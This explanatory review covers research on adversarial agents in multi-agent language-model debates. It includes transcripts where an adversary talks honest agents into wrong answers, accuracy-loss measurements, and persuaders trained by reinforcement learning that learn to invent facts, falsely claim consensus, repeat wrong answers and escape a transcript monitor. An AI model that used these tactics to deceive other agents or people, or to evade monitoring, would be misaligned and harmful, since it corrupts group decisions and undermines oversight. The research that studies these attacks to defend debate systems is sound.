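# Persuasive adversarial agents in debates among language models

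## How language models debate, and what an adversary among them can do

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and arguments, and revise their own answers over a few rounds. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text; ChatGPT runs on one. Each participant in a debate, called an agent, is a running copy of a model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. The agents are often copies of the same model, but they can still reach different answers to a hard question because a model chooses its words partly at random.

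The debate procedure normally assumes that every agent is trying to get the answer right. An adversary breaks that assumption by arguing for a wrong answer while the other agents treat it as an ordinary participant.

### The protocol

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) described the form of debate that later experiments with adversaries adopted. An earlier version of the paper had circulated since May 2023.

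1. Each agent receives the question and answers it alone, showing its reasoning. This is the first round.
2. The program that runs the debate copies the other agents' answers into each agent's input and asks for an updated answer.
3. Step 2 repeats, with the updated answers, for as many rounds as the experimenter has chosen.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

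Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, since every further agent or round costs more computation.

Copies of a model tend to give different answers when the model is unsure, so disagreement in a debate is a warning that something is wrong, and an agent that compares several derivations may find the faulty step. Debate also needs no access to a model's internals. With GPT-3.5, a single agent solved 67.0% of a set of arithmetic problems. A majority vote among several agents that never read one another's work solved 75.0%, and debate solved 81.8%, so about half of the gain came from agents reading one another's work and revising their answers. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, the three figures were 63.9%, 67.0% and 71.1%, though the gap there between voting and debate is smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

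One of their examples shows how revision can correct an agent's mistakes. The agents must count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent gives the correct answer, 595, at once. The other misreads the relation between the stones and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, it fixes the number of rubies but not the number of emeralds, and answers 560. In the third round it also answers 595.

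All this depends on agents that readily give up their answers. Du and colleagues found theirs rather "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback may be the cause. When the prompt presented the other agents' answers as additional advice, rather than as the basis for the update, the agents took longer to agree and ended up with better answers on school mathematics. It was very difficult to talk an agent out of a fact on which all the copies had agreed from the start. When the copies had differed on a fact, they quickly settled on one version, which was not always true.

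Other designs are also called multi-agent debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no agreed definition of the term, but most of the designs are similar. Of the 151 approaches in those studies, 72.2% let every agent read every other agent's messages, 86.1% pass the messages on word for word, and 81.5% use one underlying model for all the agents in a debate. These common choices help an adversary, because its argument reaches every agent in full, and an argument that persuades one copy of a model probably has a fair chance of persuading the others.

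### One question over three rounds

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, added an adversary to this protocol and printed one of the resulting debates. Three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo debate a multiple-choice question from MMLU about why programs written in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflows. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there and overwrites whatever lies next to it. The correct answer, A, is that the ready-made functions for handling text in these languages do not check whether the text fits. Answer B is that a storage check is missing in external memory. One of the three copies has instructions to argue for B.

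In the first round, the adversary works through the options one at a time. It grants that many of the standard functions do no boundary checks, but still argues that B is correct. The two honest agents, who have not yet read the other agents' answers, both choose A and give the correct reason. A vote at this point would go to A by two to one.

Each honest agent now sees one answer for A and one for B. The first honest agent switches to B, saying that B is the more encompassing explanation. The second stays with A, so the majority has shifted from A to B.

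In the third round, the second honest agent reads two solutions that both give B as the answer. It weighs specific causes against general ones, decides that B covers more, and switches too, so the whole group now agrees on the wrong answer.

Both honest agents started with the correct explanation and gave it up without anyone having to refute it, because they began asking which option was broader instead of which was true. The last agent to switch did so only after the other honest agent had begun to argue for B. It may have been persuaded by the arguments or swayed by being outnumbered two to one, and a single transcript isn't enough to tell which. The debate outwardly resembles the one about the treasure chest, because in both an agent reads what its peers wrote, finds a reason to revise, and joins them. The protocol has no step for distinguishing good revisions from bad ones.

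Amayuelas and colleagues chose this debate to show a successful attack, so it does not show how often attacks succeed. Across their experiments, an adversary reduced the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%.

### What the adversary knows and what it can do

Amayuelas and colleagues suggest that an adversary could be in the group because the agents answer to different parties, whose goals may differ. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) borrow from computer security the idea of an insider, someone with a member's ordinary access and a hidden purpose. They also give the fullest account of the adversary's position.

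Like every member, their insider knows how many agents take part, who reads whose messages and how the debate proceeds. It also knows the honest agents' system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation), has transcripts of earlier debates, and can interact with the real group a limited number of times beforehand. The adversary of Amayuelas and colleagues has far less information. It gets the question, a wrong answer to defend, the other agents' messages, and a reminder in every round to keep to its answer. Despite the reminder, it sometimes gives the correct answer. Experiments with this adversary therefore test what a model can do when simply asked to mislead, while experiments with the insider test what it can do after preparing for a particular group.

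In both cases, the adversary can do the same things during the debate. In each round it sends a message and declares an answer. It cannot alter the other agents' instructions or their messages to each other, and it has no access to their internal states or their weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model behaves. Ju and colleagues conclude that persuasion is its only means of influence, which is true in their set-up because the adversary's own answer does not count towards the result. Where it does count, the adversary can also influence the result through its vote.

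An honest agent can also argue for a wrong answer, as the agent that counted 225 gems did. But that agent was trying to solve the problem, so it changed its answer when it saw a better derivation, which an adversary would not do. Honest agents also go wrong mostly on questions that are hard for them, whereas an adversary can defend a wrong answer to any question, including ones the group would otherwise find easy. An honest agent that has read a false document is a mixed case, since it reasons in good faith from bad evidence and may still revise its answer when the others present better evidence.

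In some debates, the designer openly assigns agents opposing positions to bring out objections. Motger and colleagues list designs with an "angel" and a "devil", or with a prosecution and a defence that argue over whether a news item is fake. Whoever settles the debate can allow for these assigned positions, but an adversary in the sense used here is not labelled as an opponent.

Persuasion is also different from prompt injection, an attack that hides a command in a text for a model to follow. A message that tells the other agents to ignore their instructions and answer B would be an injection, while one that gives reasons for B, even bad ones, is an argument. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a language model receives both as text in the same input. The distinction still matters in practice, because a filter that looks for commands could catch the injection but not the argument,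 which looks like any other contribution to the debate.

### Majority vote, consensus and judge

How much an adversary can achieve depends on the decision rule, which turns the agents' answers into one result. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) distinguish three families of rules in *MALLM*, a software framework for running such debates.

Under a *majority vote*, the agents debate for a fixed number of rounds, three by default in that framework, and the answer with the most votes wins. A tie leads to another round and another vote. Whose votes count makes a large difference. Amayuelas and colleagues include the adversary's vote, so in a group of three both honest agents must be right for the correct answer to get a majority. Ju and colleagues count only the honest agents' votes, so the adversary gains nothing unless an honest agent changes its answer. The same loss of accuracy would therefore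 mean more persuasion in Ju and colleagues' set-up.

Under *consensus*, the debate continues until enough agents agree on one solution, which may mean more than half of them, more than 66%, or all. This rule gives an adversary two opportunities that a vote at a fixed time does not. It can try to get the agents to agree quickly on a wrong answer, which ends the debate before they reconsider. Or, if the rule requires unanimity and the adversary counts as a member, it can block agreement by holding out. An adversary may be able to prevent agreement even without a veto. In a game where agents had to gather at one position on a number line, Ju and colleagues' insider cut the share of games in which the honest agents agreed among themselves from 46% to 14%.

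Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared voting and consensus rules while holding everything else fixed. With a small model, Llama 3 8B, consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, partly because voting could not begin before the third round. Voting was more accurate on long murder mysteries (54.8% to 28.4%), while consensus was more accurate on the difficult knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro (36.0% to 31.1%). Approval voting, a variant that lets an agent endorse as many answers as it likes, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, often because the agents endorsed everything. This fits the agreeableness that Du and colleagues had noticed in models.

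Studies disagree about whether voting or consensus is safer against a single bad agent. Kaesberg and colleagues favour consensus because several agents have to check a statement before it stands. They found that plausible answers with small errors could easily trick agents into voting for them. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate in legal reasoning, favours voting for smaller models. It argues that pressure to agree leads these models to adopt whichever line of reasoning dominates, while voting keeps the analyses separate until the end, so one incorrect agent cannot derail the verdict. For larger models, it found that consensus generally did better. Both explanations are based on accuracy scores, not on measurements of a deliberate attack under each rule, and both may be right about different tasks and models.

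The third rule gives the decision to a *judge*, an agent that reads all the solutions and either picks one or writes its own. Motger and colleagues found a judge in 38.4% of the approaches they reviewed. An adversary then needs to convince only the judge, not the other debaters. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a simple version of this on questions that invite common misconceptions. One agent explained the true answer in neutral terms, another argued forcefully for a false one, and a third copy of the same model chose between them and rated its own confidence. Neither side could reply to the other. Even fairly small models persuaded the judge to choose false answers, and the judge was often highly confident in them. The contest was deliberately uneven, since only the agent arguing for the false answer was allowed to be persuasive,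 and it is hard to know how much a rebuttal would have helped.

### The open questions

Several factors could explain why the adversary was persuasive in the buffer-overflow debate. Its argument may have been good enough to mislead, or its confidence may have mattered more than the argument's content. It also never conceded, while the other agents were willing to, and by the last round two agents were on its side. An experiment has to vary these factors one at a time to show which of them matters.

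It is unclear whether more rounds or more agents protect the group from an adversary. Results are mixed even when all the agents are honest. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic rose with both more agents and more rounds. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly with more agents but fell slightly with more rounds. With an adversary present, the effect is even harder to predict. An extra round gives the honest agents another chance to find the error, but it also gives the adversary another turn to argue. Adding an honest agent reduces the weight of the adversary's own vote, but that agent may also be persuaded of the wrong answer and repeat it sincerely.

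## Measuring the damage one adversary does

Research on persuasive adversaries in debate begins with the experiment that produced the buffer-overflow transcript. Amayuelas and colleagues ran three-round debates among three agents, one of them an adversary. They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the smaller open models Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. All three agents in a group ran on the same model. Newer models have long since replaced all five, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed today. The experiment still matters because later studies adopted its set-up and reran its attack.

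The questions came from MMLU and three other sets. TruthfulQA covers things people commonly get wrong, MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and Scalr tests whether a model understands the legal questions put to the US Supreme Court. Amayuelas and colleagues drew 100 questions from each set and planned five runs on each sample.

### Accuracy change and adversary agreement

The study used two measures. The *accuracy change* is the accuracy of the majority vote in the last round minus its accuracy in the first. *Adversary agreement* is the share of the other agents that give the same answer as the adversary, averaged over all questions. In a group of three, there are only two other agents, so agreement on a single question can only be 0, one half or 1. As with accuracy, the result of interest is the change from the first round to the last.

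The change in agreement is more informative than its level because agreement doesn't start at zero. On MMLU, GPT-3.5's adversary already agreed with 32.5% of its peers in the first round, before the agents had read each other's answers. This happens because some honest agents pick the target answer on their own, and the adversary sometimes gives the correct one.

A fall in accuracy together with a rise in agreement with the adversary is much better evidence of persuasion than either change alone. Accuracy also falls when honest agents leave the correct answer for a wrong answer other than the adversary's, and in that case the adversary has confused them without persuading them. Agreement can rise without lowering accuracy, for instance when an agent that was already wrong switches to the adversary's answer, or when the adversary gives in and adopts the correct one.

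The table gives both changes in percentage points, with accuracy first and agreement second.

| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −29.6 / +27.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 / +39.1 | −12.2 / +32.9 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 / +20.0 | −9.2 / +17.7 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
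| Yi 1.5 9B | −8.6 / +9.8 | −16.6 / +19.4 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 / −10.0 | +2.6 / −10.4 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |

For every model except GPT-4o, accuracy fell and agreement rose on all four question sets. The worst case was Llama on the medical questions. Its honest agents were right 43.1% of the time in the first round and 15.9% in the third, which is worse than guessing among four options.

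GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. On MMLU its adversary gave the correct answer 33% of the time in the first round and 16% in the last. Most honest agents were right throughout, so when the adversary drops a correct answer, its agreement with them falls even if they all keep their answers. The adversary's additional wrong votes probably also explain most of the fall in the majority vote's accuracy, since the honest agents' own accuracy hardly changed (85.0% to 83.5%). Chance may also explain part of the fall. GPT-4o's MMLU figures are all consistent with a single pass over 100 questions, in which case a six-point drop is six questions.

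On the legal questions, GPT-4o's honest agents even improved during the debate, from 70.0% to 74.9%. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was the most resilient of the five. That may be right, but GPT-4o was also the adversary in those debates, so the results don't show whether the honest agents were hard to persuade or the adversary argued badly or with little effort.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

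Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, found losses of about the same size. A single adversary lowered the whole system's accuracy by 10–40% and increased consensus on incorrect answers by more than 30%. The increase in wrong consensus is a separate harm, because people tend to trust an answer more when they see all the agents agree.

Honest debates can also end in agreement on a wrong answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared a majority vote among three agents' initial answers with a vote after they had debated. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point with Qwen and Gemma models, and the gain with Llama was inconclusive. But it consistently raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer. Measuring how much wrong consensus an adversary causes therefore requires comparing its debates with honest debates of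 the same length. A comparison with the agents' initial answers would also count wrong consensus that debate produces without an adversary.

### What the adversary's vote costs

An adversary whose vote counts does some damage without persuading anyone, because it takes the place of an honest agent and votes for a wrong answer. The vote effect is the loss from this alone, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of its size.

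Suppose each honest agent is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody ever changes their answer. Three honest agents produce a correct majority when at least two of them are right, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If an adversary replaces one of them, both remaining agents must be right, and the probability drops to *p*². The difference is

2*p*(1 − *p*) × *p*.

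The first part, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the chance that exactly one of the two remaining honest agents is right. The last factor is the chance that the agent the adversary replaced would have been right and broken the tie.

In a larger group with an odd number *n* of agents, the correct answer needs (*n* + 1)/2 votes, and with an adversary present all of them have to come from the *n* − 1 honest agents. If honest agents are right 70% of the time, this gives:

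| Agents in the group | Correct majority, all honest | Correct majority, one fixed wrong vote | Vote effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.0% | 29.4 points |
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 18.5 points |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.6% | 9.5 points |

So in a group of three, an adversary that persuades nobody can still turn a vote that is right more than three quarters of the time into one that is right about half the time. Amayuelas and colleagues made the same calculation in an appendix for agents that are right 80% of the time, and got a fall from 89.6% to 64.0%. (Their general formula, as printed, starts the sum one vote too low, but their worked examples use the correct threshold.)

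For three agents, the vote effect peaks at 29.6 points when *p* is two thirds and falls to 9 points at 95% accuracy. Better models should therefore lose less to an adversary's vote, even if they are just as easy to persuade.

The vote effect matters for reading the first experiment because its results include two different comparisons. The headline range, a loss of 10 to almost 40 points, compares debates with an adversary to debates without one, so it includes the vote effect. The accuracy changes in the earlier table compare the last round with the first round of the same debates. The adversary votes in both rounds, so most of the vote effect cancels out. That is probably why the largest fall in the table is 29.6 points, while the headline range goes up to almost 40.

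The assumption that honest agents are right or wrong independently is not very realistic for copies of one model. *Who Convinced Whom?* points out that a majority vote corrects errors only if the voters fail independently, and that copies of a model often find the same questions hard. Llama's results on TruthfulQA allow a rough check, since its adversary almost never gave the correct answer in the first round. Each honest agent was right 48.5% of the time. If they had been independent, both would have been right on 23.5% of the questions, but the majority vote was correct on 37.0%. Some of that gap could come from three-way ties resolved in favor of the correct answer. The rest suggests that the two honest agents tended to be right on the same questions.

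When honest agents succeed and fail together, they split less often, so the adversary's vote decides fewer questions. The table is therefore closer to an upper estimate for groups of identical models. The calculation also assumes the correct answer needs an outright majority, but on questions with many options it can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered.

### Separating persuasion from the vote

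A better way to allow for the vote effect is to measure it with the same models and questions. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) did this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* for a milder problem, an honest agent that has read a false passage about the question. They compared each debate with a vote among three answers that copies of the same model gave without discussion. As many copies had read the false passage in the vote as in the debate. Any difference between the two results must therefore come from the discussion or from small differences in the prompts.

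When false passages misled one of the three agents, debate was never significantly better than the matched vote. On ETHICS, a set of everyday moral judgments, debate followed by a vote scored 7 to 12 points lower than the matched vote for all three models tested. Without false passages, the two methods did about equally well in nearly every comparison. So on the moral questions, the misled agent did more harm by debating than it could have done by voting alone.

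The misled agent was not unusually convincing, though. Becker and colleagues found that agents that had not read the passage were no more likely to switch to its answer by the next round than to the answer of another uninformed agent they disagreed with. But the misled agent differed from a given peer in 50–93% of cases, against 7–39% for an uninformed agent, so it had many more chances to win someone over. An adversary facing a group that is usually right would have at least as many chances, even if its arguments were no better than average.

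### Whose answers enter the score

Ju and colleagues score only the honest agents, which also removes the vote effect. They reran the attacks of Amayuelas and colleagues and of Kraidia and colleagues under their own rules. Each adversary used argument selection, drafting several arguments and sending the one that seemed most convincing. It debated questions from MMLU-Pro with three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B. The honest agents were right 68.9% of the time without an attack, 57.8% under the Amayuelas attack and 56.4% under the Kraidia attack.

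Losses of 11 to 13 points are smaller than the "up to 40" in the original studies, but much of the difference might come from the scoring rather than from newer models being harder to persuade. If the adversary's vote counts, a group of three could lose nearly 30 points without any persuasion.

The experiments also differ in other ways, some of which favour the adversary. Ju and colleagues instructed one of their three honest agents to be extremely suggestible, so a group without such a member would probably have lost less. But the adversary ran on Qwen3-4B, an older and smaller model than the honest agents used. The insider that Ju and colleagues trained for the purpose used the same small model and brought the honest agents down to 25.4%, a loss of 43.5 points from persuasion alone. This is more than the vote effect could cause in a group of three under the simple model.

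Even when only the honest agents' answers count, the measured damage depends on which debate is the baseline. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how honest agents revise their answers, but it also reports final accuracy. On hard mathematics problems, three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B ended the debate with 42% accuracy. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of them and argued for wrong answers, the two remaining Llama agents ended at 22%. When gpt-oss-120b was honest, they ended at 71%. The adversary therefore lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with the all-Llama debate, and by 49 compared with the debate that included an honest gpt-oss-120b.

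The adversary therefore lowered accuracy by 20 points compared with the original group, or by 49 compared with a group joined by an honest newcomer. The second comparison isolates the adversary's effect better because it changes only the newcomer's objective. But the 71% seems to include the newcomer's own answers, while the 22% does not include the adversary's. If gpt-oss-120b is better at mathematics than the other models, some of the 49-point difference is not due to persuasion.

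Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, also exclude honest agents that gave the adversary's answer from the start, since nobody had to persuade them. For the remaining agents, their System Defense Index multiplies two numbers. The first is the share of answers, over all rounds, that differ from the adversary's. The second reflects how late in the debate the agents first adopt the adversary's answer, if they ever do. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means more resistance. Its weakness is that the formula doesn't include the correct answer, so an agent that switches from the right answer to a wrong one other than the adversary's still counts as having resisted.

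The gap between persuading agents and changing the result is widest in *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Five agents debate for one round, then a judge, called the orchestrator, reads the answers, including those of any adversaries, and decides. Among the questions the group gets right without an attack, *MADBench* measures the share it gets wrong with one. With GPT-4o in every role, one adversary with a fixed target answer caused errors on 14.81% of these questions, and three adversaries with a shared target caused errors on 28.30%. These percentages match 8 questions out of 54 and 15 out of 53, so the estimates are rough.

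Across all the tests, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the correct answer switched to a wrong one. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from the answers the orchestrator read, and little from honest agents changing sides. One debate makes this a bit less certain. Two honest agents began with the correct answer, the film *Avatar*, while three adversaries argued for *Endgame*. By the end, one honest agent called the question inconclusive and the other ambiguous, and the orchestrator chose *Endgame*. Neither honest agent had adopted the adversaries' answer, but both had stopped defending the right one. If the 3.26% figure leaves out such cases, it understates how much the adversaries influenced the honest agents.

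Liu and colleagues also ran the attack with three adversaries on newer models. The share of spoiled questions fell to 6.90% with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra, which would be 2 questions out of 61. Because the adversaries ran on the newer models too, the honest agents and the orchestrator may have become better at spotting bad arguments, or the adversaries may have become less likely to make them.

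## How the quality of the argument changes the swing

A simple adversary asks a language model for an argument and sends the first reply. It could put in more effort by writing several arguments and choosing the best, looking up supporting text, or learning from experience which arguments work. Each of these should increase the damage if honest agents change their answers because of what the adversary writes, but should make little difference if they change mainly because somebody keeps disagreeing with them.

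### Several drafts and extra reading

Amayuelas and colleagues tried two ways to improve the adversary's arguments, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. In the first, the adversary writes several drafts and sends the one that a second model rates most convincing. In the second, the adversary also reads web text related to the question, since a better-informed agent might argue better. The table gives the change in percentage points from the first round to the last, first for the majority vote's accuracy and then for agreement with the adversary.

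| Adversary | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −25.6 / +40.1 | +2.6 / −10.4 |
| Best of several drafts | −32.4 / +30.0 | −5.0 / −9.2 |
| Extra text | −23.3 / +39.0 | +0.5 / +2.5 |

Choosing among drafts lowered each group's accuracy by about seven points more than the original attack did. With GPT-3.5, though, agreement with the adversary rose by ten points less than under the original attack. More convincing arguments should have raised it further, so the chosen drafts may have led the honest agents away from correct answers without persuading them to accept the adversary's. The result could also be due to chance, since the sample had only 100 questions. The extra text made no clear difference with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4o, it made agreement rise slightly instead of falling, but accuracy ended up only two points lower than under the original attack.

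Selection may have so little effect because drafts from one model tend to be similar, so the best one is not much better than the average. The rating model also picks what looks convincing in general, which may not be what persuades these particular agents.

Argument selection also adds little with newer models. Ju and colleagues reran the two older attacks that use selection, and also tested an adversary that ran on the same small model and was instructed to mislead but did not select arguments. Against this adversary, the honest agents ended at 61.0% accuracy, only three to five points higher than under the attacks with selection. The benefit of selection may be even smaller if the adversaries' instructions also differed in quality.

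GPT-4o's small losses in the first experiment left it unclear whether its honest agents resisted well or its adversary argued badly. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence that the adversary argued badly. It tested GPT-4o with three turns of misleading persuasion on MMLU-Pro questions. Averaged over seven ways of arguing, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.3%. It abandoned about half of its correct answers, which suggests that it is not especially hard to persuade. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier debates, because MMLU-Pro questions are harder and GPT-4o had no honest peer to back it up.

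### Persuaders trained for effect

Training can change how a model argues, which choosing among its drafts does not. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the successful attempts, so the model gradually produces more like them. A persuader succeeds when the listener changes its answer.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) measures a persuader's success as the share of facts on which it talks another model out of the true answer and into a particular false one. The listener's resistance is the remaining share. Each score therefore describes a pair of models, and a persuader may do well against one listener and badly against another.

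Ju and colleagues took three persuaders that other researchers had developed to persuade single listeners and tested whether they would also work on a group. They used the same questions and honest agents as in the reruns, and the losses in the table again exclude the adversary's own vote.

| Adversary | Honest agents' accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – |
| Untrained model, first draft | 61.0% | 7.9 |
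| ToMAP, trained to anticipate objections | 60.1% | 8.8 |
| Best of several drafts (Amayuelas and colleagues) | 57.8% | 11.1 |
| Best of several drafts (Kraidia and colleagues) | 56.4% | 12.5 |
| Persuader trained on psychological strategies | 53.5% | 15.4 |
| P-RL, trained by reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 26.1 |
| Insider trained on this group | 25.4% | 43.5 |

Training a model to persuade does not always make it much more damaging. ToMAP did barely more damage than a model with no training in persuasion. The persuader trained on psychological strategies, from the study that defined the success score, did about twice as much damage as the untrained model, and P-RL did more than three times as much.

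P-RL comes from *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026). According to Ju and colleagues, it was trained in about 52,000 live episodes. It uses a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The untrained adversary uses a slightly newer model with four billion, so P-RL's larger effect is unlikely to come from greater general ability.

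When a persuader is rewarded only for changing minds, making things up is an easy way to earn the reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small models with a reward that depended only on how far the listener's belief moved. Against a listener set up to be stubborn, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the four-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the eight-billion-parameter one. On a test set named after London's Old Bailey criminal court, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

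After 100 steps of training against a neutral listener, the persuader used false information 73% of the time. After the same training against a stubborn listener, it did so almost always. This is a little worrying for anyone who hopes to protect a group by making its members harder to persuade, since an adversary that trains against them may learn to lie more. However, the listeners in these games often couldn't check a claim. An invented fact should do less harm when the honest agents know the subject well or can work out the answer themselves.

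### An adversary that practises on its own group

Ju and colleagues' insider had an advantage over the other trained persuaders because it practised against a simulation of the group it was going to join. The simulation was a second model that had learned from transcripts of earlier debates to imitate the honest agents' replies. During practice, the insider earned a reward when most of the simulated agents settled on its target answer. In the real debate, it drafted several messages, used the simulation to predict how the group would react to each, and sent the most promising one.

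The table gives the honest agents' accuracy with both the training and the choice among drafts, with each alone, and with neither. Comparing these results shows how much each contributes.

| | First draft | Draft chosen with the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Trained model | 31.9% | 25.4% |

Choosing drafts with the simulation lowered accuracy by about six points, while training the model lowered it by 29 or 30. Each effect was about the same size with or without the other. So even a selection method built around these particular agents gained little more than the general ratings did in the earlier attacks. Selection seems to be limited by the drafts available, and an untrained model rarely writes one that works.

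These four versions also nearly isolate the effect of wording, because they differ only in the arguments they send. All of them use the same underlying model, face the same honest agents and questions, and declare the same wrong answer in every round. The group's score fell by 7.9 points when the adversary supported that answer with an ordinary argument, and by 43.5 when it used the best arguments. At least in this group, which had one deliberately suggestible member, most of the damage depended on what the adversary wrote.

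The simulation provides some independent support. Ju and colleagues compared it with simpler models that predict each agent's next answer from the previous answers alone. When an honest agent was about to change its answer, the simpler models predicted the new answer correctly in 45–46% of cases, while the simulation, which reads the agents' messages, did so in 65.5%. Part of the gap may arise because the simulation also reads the question, but the previous answers alone were clearly not enough to predict these changes.

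The comparison with P-RL is less direct because P-RL learned to persuade a single listener and had no practice with this group or these questions, while the insider had practiced with both. When Ju and colleagues tested the two in the domain where P-RL had trained, they did about equally well. The insider's lead therefore reflects preparation at least as much as a better method of persuading. That preparation took fairly little data, about 3,000 recorded debates and another 3,000 live ones. An LLM monitor that read the transcripts identified the insider much less often than it identified the earlier persuaders.

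The insider did as much damage on four question sets it had never seen as on the questions it had practised on, so it probably learned something about how the honest agents respond to arguments. Results were more uneven with other honest agents. In the number-line game, the insider trained for that game was the strongest attacker against four of six other models but had no effect on Gemma-3-12B.

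### What the insider's arguments look like

Ju and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that the insider learned in training, none of which requires a good reason for the wrong answer. The insider presents a derivation that appears to lead to the target answer, asserts confidently that the answer is right, or says that the group has already agreed on it.

One of the printed exchanges combines all three. The agents have to give the result Python returns for the sum of the list 1, 2, 3, 4. In the first round, all three honest agents answer 10, which is correct. The insider writes out the addition, gives the total as 12, calls the calculation correct, and declares a final consensus on 12. In the next round, a neutral honest agent, one without the instruction to be suggestible, writes that it agrees with the insider's calculation and changes its answer from 10 to 12.

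This agent had got the sum right a moment earlier, and both of its honest peers agreed with it. The argument that changed its answer contains a false statement that any of these models could have checked by adding four small numbers. The wrong answer in the buffer-overflow debate had a superficial appeal as the broader explanation, but the wrong answer here had none. So an argument's "quality" can only mean how much it affects other models, which may have little to do with whether a careful reader would accept it.

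The debate format may have helped the insider. The honest agents could reply only with one to three sentences and an answer. An agent with room to redo the addition might have noticed the mistake.

### Visible reasoning, length and repetition

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested whether reasoning makes models more persuasive and harder to persuade. They used both ordinary models and reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. An operator can send this reasoning to the other agents or withhold it. Seven models tried to persuade one another in pairs, and some were tested both with reasoning switched on and with it off. On factual questions from MMLU, the persuader argued for a wrong option after the listener had answered correctly. The persuasion rate is the share of these cases in which the listener switched to that option.

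Showing the listener the persuader's reasoning along with its argument raised the persuasion rate by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the persuader reason without showing that reasoning did not reliably help. The rate fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the persuaders mainly by giving the listener more to read.

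To find out what in the working had this effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text, including padding and a repeated conclusion, both as long as the original.

| What accompanies the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own working | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens (fragments of text) | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
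| Another model's working on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding had most of the persuasive effect of the real working, and repeating the conclusion had more than either. Content still affected the listeners, though, because another model's working made the argument less persuasive than no working. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. A likely explanation is that another model's working often points to a different answer, while padding contradicts nothing. If so, the listeners detected conflict between a text and its conclusion but not a lack of support.

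The insider's message about the sum is only a few lines long, so length can't explain its effect, but it gives the wrong total, or the letter of that option, seven times. This resembles the repeated conclusion, which was the most effective text in Zhao and colleagues' test. The insider may have discovered the same weakness through trial and error.

Models with weaker general ability were easier to persuade, but a stronger persuader made no obvious difference to the result. This agrees with the debates on MMLU-Pro, where a trained insider with four billion parameters misled honest agents running on a newer model with nine billion. An operator therefore can't assume that a group is safe because its members are more capable than the adversary.

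Listeners were harder to persuade when they could reason before replying. The persuasion rate fell by 3.4 points if the persuader's working was hidden and by 10.4 points if it was visible. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step had a similar but smaller effect. Reasoning models in a group therefore resist persuasion better but also produce the long texts that persuade others. Averaged over the pairs, showing the working raised persuasion more than the listener's reasoning lowered it. These experiments had no honest third party, though, and in a debate where every agent shows its working, the honest agents' messages also become more persuasive.

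The absolute rates should be treated with some caution. The correct answer was always option A and the target always option D, and reversing the two changed the rates but not the pattern across models. Each test also consisted of a single message, so the listener couldn't ask a question or object.

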